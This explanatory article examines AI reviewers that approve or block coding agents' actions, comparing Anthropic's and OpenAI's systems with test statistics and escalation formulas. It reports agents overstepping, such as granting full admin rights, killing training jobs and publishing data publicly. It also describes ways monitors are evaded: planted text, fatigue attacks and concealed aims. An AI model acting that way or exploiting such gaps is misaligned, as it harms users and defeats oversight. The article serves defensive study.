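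The reviewer is a second Codex agent whose only job is to decide whether the requested action should run. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this separation matters because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat the boundary as an obstacle. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool output, though not its private reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, but rarely does. For the branch deletion, which needs network access, this reviewer would probably see the list of branches. The extra information makes some cases easier to judge, but it also exposes the reviewer to the persuasion and planted text that Anthropic wanted to keep out.

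Of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, 720 went to the AI reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user. If an organisation's agents took 10,000 actions an hour in these proportions, people would read three requests an hour instead of 720. At two minutes each, the three requests would take six minutes.

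The snapshot measures interruptions but does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. OpenAI also warns that the proportions depend on the task and the sandbox setup.

A user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then assesses the request again, taking the user's approval into account, but it can still refuse if the organisation's policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

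### False alarms and misses in the first tests

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the organisation.

| | False alarms, real actions | Misses, real overreach | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

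The reasoning stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some harmful actions that the fast stage had stopped. Suppose 10 in 10,000 reviewed actions are harmful. The fast stage alone would stop about 9 of them, along with about 850 harmless actions. The two stages together would stop about 8 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. Few users would accept about 810 more interruptions to prevent one more harmful action, unless that action could destroy something irreplaceable.

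The reasoning stage makes the reviewer stricter about what it calls dangerous and also better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. By the signal detection formulas given earlier, the criterion rises from about 0 to 0.85 and sensitivity rises from about 2.9 to 3.6. These figures are rough because the catch rate and the false-alarm rate come from different sets of actions.

The 17% miss rate is the most informative result but also the least precise. The reviewer missed about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Each of the 52 actions was either refused by an employee or flagged by somebody afterwards. The set therefore excludes harm that nobody noticed, which an AI reviewer might also miss more often.

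In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might overwrite the shared history of the code, which the user hadn't asked for. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to correct this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Vague requests are a problem for any reviewer, but a person reviewing actions taken on their own request at least knows what they meant.

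OpenAI tested its reviewer's usability and safety separately. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from March 2026 that users had approved. The 0.9% it denied were all false alarms if the users were always right, but people often approve by habit, so some denials may have been correct. In the safety test, it caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, such as unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. This rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 83% on real overreach, because the cases are different and synthetic ones may be easier to recognise.

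On synthetic prompt injections, OpenAI's reviewer caught 99.3% of attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering. They report that when the reviewer let these added cases through, it was mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to block. Researchers often agreed with those ratings, so the catch rate also depends on who decides what counts as harmful.

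### Results from the summer of 2026

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the reviewer. Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic some of the attacks that got past the reviewer. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

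Across the attacks Anthropic knew about and those it did not, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unknown attacks is better evidence of a general improvement, because a developer can fix known cases one by one. Anthropic cautions that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, since the testers designed the attacks to find weaknesses. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the strengthened version, so it is unclear whether the reviewer got better at telling attacks from legitimate actions or just flags more of both.

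Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without a reviewer. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about two-thirds. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the reduction can't be attributed to the reviewer alone. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available in July, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

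Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. In the comparison of flagged sessions described earlier, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of sessions with auto mode and 6.3% with manual approval, and auto mode did better at every severity level that Anthropic examined. But the comparison was not randomised, and the two groups may have differed in more than the type of user. If the safety pipeline flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, for example because they ran longer, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if it prevented no harm.

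Another figure comes from the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is doing real work there. It could be, but false alarms alone might produce the same figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block:

1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10

Someone would have to look at the blocked actions to find out whether the reviewer was right to block them. Anthropic describes three from inside the company. In one, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control. In another, an agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of running software and to delete others, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent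 tried to publish the report on a public site instead. The reviewer was clearly right to block all three. A fixed rule might have struggled with the billing case, because catching the error required comparing the role with the request. But Anthropic chose the examples, so they don't show how often the reviewer is right.

### AI review of finished code

Auto mode does not check edits inside the project, and Auto-review does not check what happens inside the sandbox, so an agent can write faulty code without either system intervening. To catch such code, many projects use a different kind of AI reviewer that comments on a pull request before anyone merges it.

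OpenAI uses one on every pull request inside the company. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the developers explain that they accepted somewhat more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment should appear only if its expected value is positive:

chance it is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

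Suppose a reviewer's comment has a 60% chance of being right. If right, it saves an hour. Checking it takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes ten more. The expected value is 36 − 5 − 4 = 27 minutes, so the comment is worth making. If the problem would take only five minutes to fix later, the value is 3 − 5 − 4 = −6 minutes, and the reviewer should not comment. When such a reviewer makes no comments, it may have found nothing, or it may not have been confident enough to comment. The developers warn that teams may start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

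Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, the agent that writes code, and it did slightly worse on Codex's code. A change followed 46% of its comments on pull requests written by Codex alone, compared with 53% on those written by people. The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex's code. This could be a sign of shared blind spots, but Codex may also make errors that are harder to find.

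AI reviewers do much worse on a harder test. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten recent coding agents long series of requests drawn from 140 real projects and used hidden tests to check whether each implementation was correct. They then asked the same ten models to review some of the implementations. They took 109 wrong implementations from each model and paired each with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request, for a total of 2,180 items.

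The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. No model's rejection rate for wrong code exceeded its rejection rate for correct code by more than 15 percentage points. The difference would be 100 points for a perfect reviewer and zero for guessing.

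AI reviewers stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with testers but did poorly here because the tasks are very different. Anybody who reads a command that deletes a database can see that it looks dangerous. The code here had already satisfied the agent that wrote it, and agents usually submit code only after it passes their own tests, so the remaining errors are likely to be hard to notice. A good result on dangerous commands is therefore not evidence that the same model can tell whether a program works.

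Information from outside the model helped more. When the agents were told that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the work, they completed 59% of the series instead of 51%. Naming the failing test helped more than repeating the message. Trębacz and colleagues also found that their code reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run the code. It therefore makes sense to give an AI reviewer independent test results rather than rely on its reading alone.

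### Does the reviewer share the agent's blind spots?

An AI reviewer offers much less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent proposes 10 harmful actions per 1,000, and its reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions in a general test. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the agent's, one harmful action gets through. But if the reviewer misses 40% of the mistakes this agent makes, four get through. The protection therefore depends on the reviewer's miss rate on actions the agent has already misjudged.

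Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so independent reviewers may become harder to find as models improve. When one model graded others, it tended to overrate those weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct if it had made the same mistake.

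The models in that research are now old, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between two different kinds of AI judge. The errors remained correlated when each company's higher-tier model did the judging. Both results come from grading answers rather than blocking actions, so neither gives a miss rate for auto mode.

Anthropic's test on 52 real actions partly addresses the objection. Claude had proposed those actions and a Claude model reviewed them, so the 17% miss rate includes many of the errors that agent and reviewer share. The rate excludes errors that the people present also failed to notice. Tests on synthetic attacks provide weaker evidence about shared errors, because a tester chose the harmful action and the agent did not have to misjudge anything.

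One possible remedy is to use a reviewer model from another company. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The findings of different models also overlapped less than those of two Claude sessions. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer. The weakest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude did when reviewing its own work. Song also excluded one set of Claude reviews because its origin was uncertain, and could not fully verify the rest.

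*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution without running it and wrote a final version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Author | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
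| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired 26 of Codex's programs and broke 5, while Codex repaired only 3 of Claude's and broke 13. So a reviewer from another company made the work worse when it was the weaker programmer. Codex also improved its own drafts considerably, so a model can find some of its own mistakes when it starts afresh. These reviewers rewrote the code. A reviewer that could only allow or block would instead do damage by stopping good work. A reviewer's measured performance on the agent's real mistakes is a better basis for choosing it than the company that made it.

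When AI reviews AI-written pull requests on GitHub, the author and reviewer usually come from the same product. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 such pull requests. About 84% had a reviewer from the same product and 18% had one from another product; a few had both. Three of the four products with enough data commented more on their own pull requests than on other products', by 58% to 65% on average, whereas one would expect fewer comments if they went easy on their own work. However, a minority of pull requests with many comments accounted for most of the difference.

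Those extra comments do not show that the reviews were better, because the pull requests differed in size, language and project, and nobody knew which ones contained errors. Two products may also run on the same model. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not test for shared failures, but they propose an experiment with known defects and reviewers that vary in how similar they are to the author.

If a similar AI doesn't review an agent's pull request, it may get no review at all. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found an AI review for only 8.8% of the pull requests they attributed to agents, though their method can miss reviews and does not count human ones. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest.

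### Trusting the reports of other tools

AI reviewers can also inherit mistakes from the tools that give them information. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with static analysers, programs that look for faults in code without running it. They collected 916 pairs of functions, each a vulnerable version and its repair, and asked language models to judge them with different notes from an analyser. Some notes were true, while others falsely stated that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.

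False assurances reduced the models' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. Liu and Gao found the same pattern when they repeated the test on seven new models. True notes hardly improved accuracy.

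This resembles automation bias in people. The causes may differ, but the resemblance gives less reason to hope that an AI reviewer avoids the problem. Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help. Having the model check each of the analyser's statements against the code in a separate step, then showing it the ones that had failed, worked better. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and not statistically significant.

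Liu and Gao tested isolated functions in C and C++, not auto mode or Auto-review, but their result is relevant to deciding what information a reviewer should receive. Anthropic withholds tool output from its reviewer, which protects it from some false assurances but also deprives it of true information. A reviewer that does receive tool output should verify a claim that something is safe before relying on it.

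### Responsibility in teams of agents

Adding AI reviewers to a team may also make every agent less likely to deal with a problem, because another agent could do it. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, with one agent managing the project and eight writing the code.

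In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14.

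Teams of copies of a model chose less safety than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Testing a model alone therefore does not show how a team of copies will behave, and a good result on one task is weak evidence of how a team will do on another.

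On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues then gave each programmer a reviewer, let the programmers review one another, or had the manager review everything. They repeated each arrangement with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these closed the gap reliably. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not work either.

Records of the agents' work show that teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to repair it if they did. These differences may explain most of the gap on the sepsis task, which shrank from an average of 24 points to 4 when the researchers controlled for them. However, an AI model had labelled the behaviours, and on the news task they explained the gap consistently for only one model. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a well-supported explanation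 for the sepsis result and a weaker one for the news result.

The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. On the news task, it brought teams to within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. An independent ethics lead also helped when teams of Claude Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals. All the agents tested were Claude models. The researchers also took the single agent's choice as the standard, so their results do not show that this choice was the right balance between patients and cost.

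The finding complicates OpenAI's case for giving the reviewer a narrow job. Such a reviewer has no task of its own to finish, which should make it more likely to refuse requests. But if it judges only whether each request may leave the sandbox, it won't check whether the finished program is safe. An organisation that uses several agents needs to make a particular agent or person responsible for that check, with the authority to act on the result.

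### What the companies advise against

OpenAI says in its documentation that Auto-review does not guarantee security and should complement a well-designed sandbox and other monitoring. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands it should have left to the user. They also advise against relying on it to detect a model that deliberately hides its aims, because it reviews only requests at the edge of the sandbox, not the work inside. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI has since added a separate system that monitors every use of tools by outside customers for signs of misalignment, which takes significant computing power.

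Anthropic has strengthened some limits since March. By default, auto mode now refuses to send code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add other actions that auto mode will refuse even if the user asks.

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise switch off permission checks, and for tasks where careful approval is not worth the effort. The company called it "arguably a regression" for anyone who examines every action. Auto mode has since become the default for many users who never compared it with the alternatives, although the advice to personally review high-stakes production changes still stands.

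## Deciding which actions go to a person

Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally is a routing rule: it sends one kind of action to a person and leaves the rest to automatic checks. More generally, an action should go to a person when the harm they would prevent, on average, is worth more than the attention the review uses up:

chance the action is harmful × chance the person stops it × cost of the harm > cost of the review

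Suppose a command has a 1 in 100 chance of doing $5,000 of damage, and the reviewer would recognise the danger 60% of the time. A review then prevents $30 of damage on average. If the review takes five minutes and the reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, it costs $5 and is worth doing. If the possible damage were only $500, the review would prevent $3 of damage on average, which is less than it costs.

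The chance that the person stops the action is easy to overlook. A reviewer who can't tell what a command does will prevent little harm, however dangerous the command is. Under the rule, only harm that would otherwise happen counts, so a review adds nothing if a fixed check already stops the action. The downsides of a review include the reviewer's time, the agent's wait and any harmless actions the reviewer refuses. Each request may also make the reviewer less careful with the next one, which is harder to measure.

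### Four grounds for escalation

Organisations usually decide whether to send an action to a person based on how reversible it is, how much is at stake, how unsure the AI reviewer is, and whether the case is new. Reversibility and stakes affect the severity of harm in the formula, while uncertainty and novelty affect the estimated chance of harm. None of these factors shows whether a person would judge the action better than the AI reviewer would.

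Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions also run, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The middle tier is useful only if the operator reads the notice in time to undo the action.

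To judge the stakes, an organisation could borrow the 0-to-10 scale that Anthropic used to grade flagged sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

The text of a command does not always show everything the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that Claude Code's auto mode allowed because the user had asked for exactly those commands. One ran a deployment tool that also replaced a source file with a comment. The other updated a database and also dropped three of its tables. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a short report of its effects. The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw records. A sandbox run cannot show some effects, such as how a customer will react to an email.

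An AI reviewer's uncertainty is a useful reason to send an action to a person only if the reviewer is unsure in the cases it gets wrong. If it is confidently mistaken about what the user agreed to, it won't escalate the action. The decision to escalate also has to depend on the stakes, because a 1% doubt about deleting a database matters more than a 40% doubt about reformatting a file.

New cases deserve a person's attention because error rates from past cases may not apply to them. Once a person has approved a new kind of action, the organisation may want to let similar ones through without another review. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises limiting these standing approvals to a specific command, resource or form of input. For high-risk actions, it advises either not allowing standing approvals or having someone reconfirm them regularly.

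AWS also recommends that fixed rules, not an AI model, ultimately determine an action's risk tier, because planted text could cause a model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. The rules can use facts about the request, such as its timing, its source and how often similar requests arrive. Fixed rules can't account for what the user meant, so a sensible compromise is to let the AI reviewer move an action to a stricter tier but never to a looser one.

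Under the same guidance, even low-risk changes need one person's approval. For a busy coding agent, that would bring back most of the approval prompts. Products differ in which actions they check. In tests reported in *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), the coding agent Qwen Code checked every shell command, whereas Claude Code uses fixed rules to let many through.

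The table applies the formula to seven actions, using invented figures. The reviewer is assumed throughout to stop 60% of harmful actions and cost $1 a minute.

| Action | Can people undo it? | Chance of harm | Cost of the harm | Harm a review prevents | Cost of the review | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformat project files | Yes | 1 in 1,000 | $20 | $0.01 | $0.50 | Run |
| Delete 12 merged branches from the server | Mostly | 1 in 50 | $50 | $0.60 | $3 | Run and notify |
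| Delete 12 unmerged branches from the server | Perhaps not | 1 in 10 | $8,000 | $480 | $10 | Ask |
| Email one customer about a delay | No | 1 in 50 | $100 | $1.20 | $2 | Run |
| Send that email to 40,000 customers | No | 1 in 50 | $50,000 | $600 | $10 | Ask |
| Install a package new to the project | Partly | 1 in 2,000 | $20,000 | $6 | $5 | Ask |
| Retry a failed deployment with its safety check off | Perhaps not | 1 in 5 | $10,000 | $1,200 | $10 | Block |

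An email to one person and a mass mailing are both impossible to unsend, but only the mass mailing is worth a review. A rule that escalated every irreversible action would make a person review every message the agent sends. However, an agent could send 40,000 single emails that each fall below the threshold for review, so the organisation also needs a cap on the total number sent.

The formula favours having a person review the deployment, but automatically blocking any deployment that fails the check takes less work and is more reliable. The agent can still fix whatever caused the failure.

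The chance of harm is the hardest figure to estimate, but four of the seven decisions would stay the same even if the estimate were ten times too high or too low. The other three, on the merged branches, the single email and the package, could change.

### Most flagged actions are harmless

An AI reviewer's flag seems a natural reason to involve a person, but most flags are false alarms when harmful actions are rare. The share of flags that are real depends on three rates:

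share of flags that are real = (harmful share × catch rate) ÷ (harmful share × catch rate + harmless share × false-alarm rate)

In Anthropic's first tests, auto mode caught 83% of harmful actions and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless ones. If 10 in 10,000 actions are harmful, it flags about 8 of them and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so about one in six flagged actions is harmful.

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of flags that are real |
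|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |

Half of the flags would be real only if about one action in 210 were harmful. As agents improve and take fewer harmful actions, a larger share of flags will be false, even if the AI reviewer works as well as before. With 10 harmful actions in 10,000, halving the false-alarm rate would raise the share of flags that are real from 17% to 29%, while catching every harmful action would raise it only to 20%.

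A person who reads only the flagged requests still has a much easier task than one who reads everything. They see 48 requests instead of 10,000, and one in six is harmful instead of one in 1,000. People tend to miss things that are rare, so this person should miss a smaller share of the harmful requests they see.

But it matters what the person's answer does. Suppose an action is stopped only if the AI reviewer flags it and a person confirms the flag. If the person recognises 60% of the harmful actions among the flags, the overall catch rate falls from 83% to about 50%:

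0.83 × 0.60 ≈ 0.50

If we assume that reviewers catch 60% of the harmful actions flagged to them, about 5 of the 10 harmful actions are stopped instead of 8. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6%, which would make the overall catch rate about 11%, though they were not working through a list of flagged actions.

A person can raise the catch rate only by stopping actions that the AI reviewer allowed. In this example, fewer than two of the roughly 9,950 allowed actions are harmful. Reading them all would be a poor use of time, and in Anthropic's experiment people added only 6 catches to the AI reviewer's 937. Having a person review only the few allowed actions with very high stakes makes more sense.

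### Blocking instead of asking

Instead of asking a person about each flagged action, a system can block the action and let the agent look for another way. The block already prevents any harm the action would have caused, so reviewing it afterward can only recover useful work, at the risk of allowing something harmful.

Suppose a person reviews the 48 flags and releases 36 of the 40 harmless actions. At a 60% catch rate, they also release about 3.3 harmful ones. If an unnecessary block costs $5, releasing the 36 harmless actions saves $180. The reviews take two minutes each and cost $96 in total, which leaves $84. Asking a person is then worthwhile only if the average harmful action does less than about $25 of damage. If an unnecessary block costs $200, perhaps because the agent can't continue without that step, the limit rises to about $2,100.

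Anthropic chose blocking because an agent can usually recover from a false alarm with a single retry. A person still takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Three consecutive blocks are fairly strong evidence of a problem because unrelated false alarms are unlikely to occur in a row, although an agent that keeps retrying the same harmless command could also cause them. In a long session, 20 total blocks are weaker evidence, since a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce that many in about 5,000 harmless actions.

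Approval prompts work badly when nobody is there to answer them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a scheduled run stops and waits for someone to open the session if an action matches a rule that requires a prompt, or if the agent reaches the limit on blocked actions. A job that starts on Friday evening could stall until Monday. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default.

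If a reviewer doesn't answer, the default is usually to block the action, but blocking isn't always safe. If an agent is halfway through moving a database, refusing the next step might leave the database unusable. Before the agent starts a task like this, the organisation should decide what happens if no one answers.

### Experiments on people and AI working together

Giving a person the final say over an AI reviewer's verdict is meant to produce better decisions than either would make alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

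The result depended on which was better at the task. If people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. If the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One experiment showed both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. A person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems they studied, as in a review where someone must confirm each flag. Combinations of people and AI did worse on decisions among fixed options than on creative tasks, and approving or refusing a command is a decision among fixed options.

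*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, but newer evidence suggests that the problem persists. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reviewed 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the 2024 analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

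AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with the better of the human alone and the AI alone uses 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Results varied widely, so the average is a weak guide to any single use, such as reviewing commands.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The researchers call this finding exploratory, and only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI fixed, separate parts. Still, it suggests that a person should not simply repeat the AI reviewer's work. In the branch case, the AI reviewer could judge whether the deletion is destructive, and the user could say whether they meant the shared server.

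### A simulation of a tired reviewer

The rule for escalation becomes more complicated if each request makes the reviewer less reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, many chosen for being ambiguous or disguised. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions that should be blocked. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and an AI model scored the rest. Actions that scored at or above a threshold went to a person, and the others ran.

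Turan assigned these costs to each outcome:

| Label | Cost if the action runs | Cost if it goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Deserves a block | 50 | 1 |

With these costs, an action that should be either allowed or blocked should go to a person if the chance that it should be blocked is more than 2%, because 50 × 0.02 = 1. The risk scores did not separate safe actions from dangerous ones well enough in the hard cases to bring that chance below 2%, so escalating almost everything had the lowest total cost.

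However, the cost table assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Turan then replaced this perfect reviewer with one who gets tired:

chance of catching a harmful action = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every harmful action in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 60% after 45 reviews and 20% after 65, where it stays. A harmless request therefore takes up the reviewer's time and also lowers the chance of catching a harmful one later.

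| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating too few actions lets dangerous ones run without review, but escalating too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous ones. With a reviewer capacity of 25, escalating 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was escalated.

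Turan's study is a simulation on 125 actions with no human reviewers. Turan chose a formula for reviewer fatigue instead of measuring it, and the result follows largely from that choice. To estimate how much people disagree about risk, the study also had three AI personas label the actions in place of human raters. The personas agreed only moderately. The pragmatic one called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45.

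The best shares in the table are not targets for real deployments, because two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, whereas perhaps one in 1,000 is in ordinary use. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in the session. If real reviewers start that low, sending them fewer requests has limited benefit. The simulation is more useful as evidence that unnecessary requests can reduce safety, which is plausible given that the testers' catch rate fell to 5%.

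An attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions under a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions. A policy that escalated 26% was effective against it until about 100, but by 250 the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy. Limiting how many requests one agent can send to a person would help, provided the agent stops at the limit.

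### Learning when to defer to a person

Turan's threshold depends only on how risky an action looks. Methods from research on "learning to defer" also estimate how likely the reviewer is to be right, and pass them a case only if they are more likely to be right than the AI model. If the model has a 70% chance of judging a command correctly and the available reviewer has a 55% chance, the model should decide, even though its judgment is quite uncertain.

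With a team, this rule could send every difficult case to the best reviewer, who would soon have too many. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system called DeCCaF to avoid this. It learns from past decisions how likely each person is to be right on a given case, giving more weight to serious errors. It then looks for the best way to divide a whole batch of cases without exceeding anyone's limit.

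In tests on simulated bank account applications with nine synthetic fraud analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It did significantly better than an existing method in five of six settings, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive.

DeCCaF needs a record of correct and incorrect decisions, and the tests used about 2,900 decisions per analyst. Banks can often collect such a record because fraud tends to be discovered, but bad approvals of an agent's commands may not be. DeCCaF also assumes that analysts do not tire and that cases arrive in batches, whereas an agent's requests arrive one at a time and the agent waits for each answer.

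*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that accounts for fatigue when it assigns cases to a person. It assumes that the person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls as they handle more cases. FALCON learns by trial and error which cases to pass on, while keeping the person's workload between a lower and an upper limit. It was more accurate than earlier methods on four image datasets, regardless of how much of the work the AI did.

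All the people in those tests were simulated too. Their accuracy depended only on how many cases they had handled, not on how hard a case was, and they did not recover until the next session. In Mackworth's radar experiments, a half-hour break restored performance, which suggests that real reviewers can recover sooner.

Another approach tracks how well the person is doing instead of assuming a fatigue curve. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trained a system that also uses whether the person's recent answers were right. They tested it partly by replaying the real answers of three people who had labelled images. It improved accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over a method that ignores changes over time, though the smallest gain could be chance.

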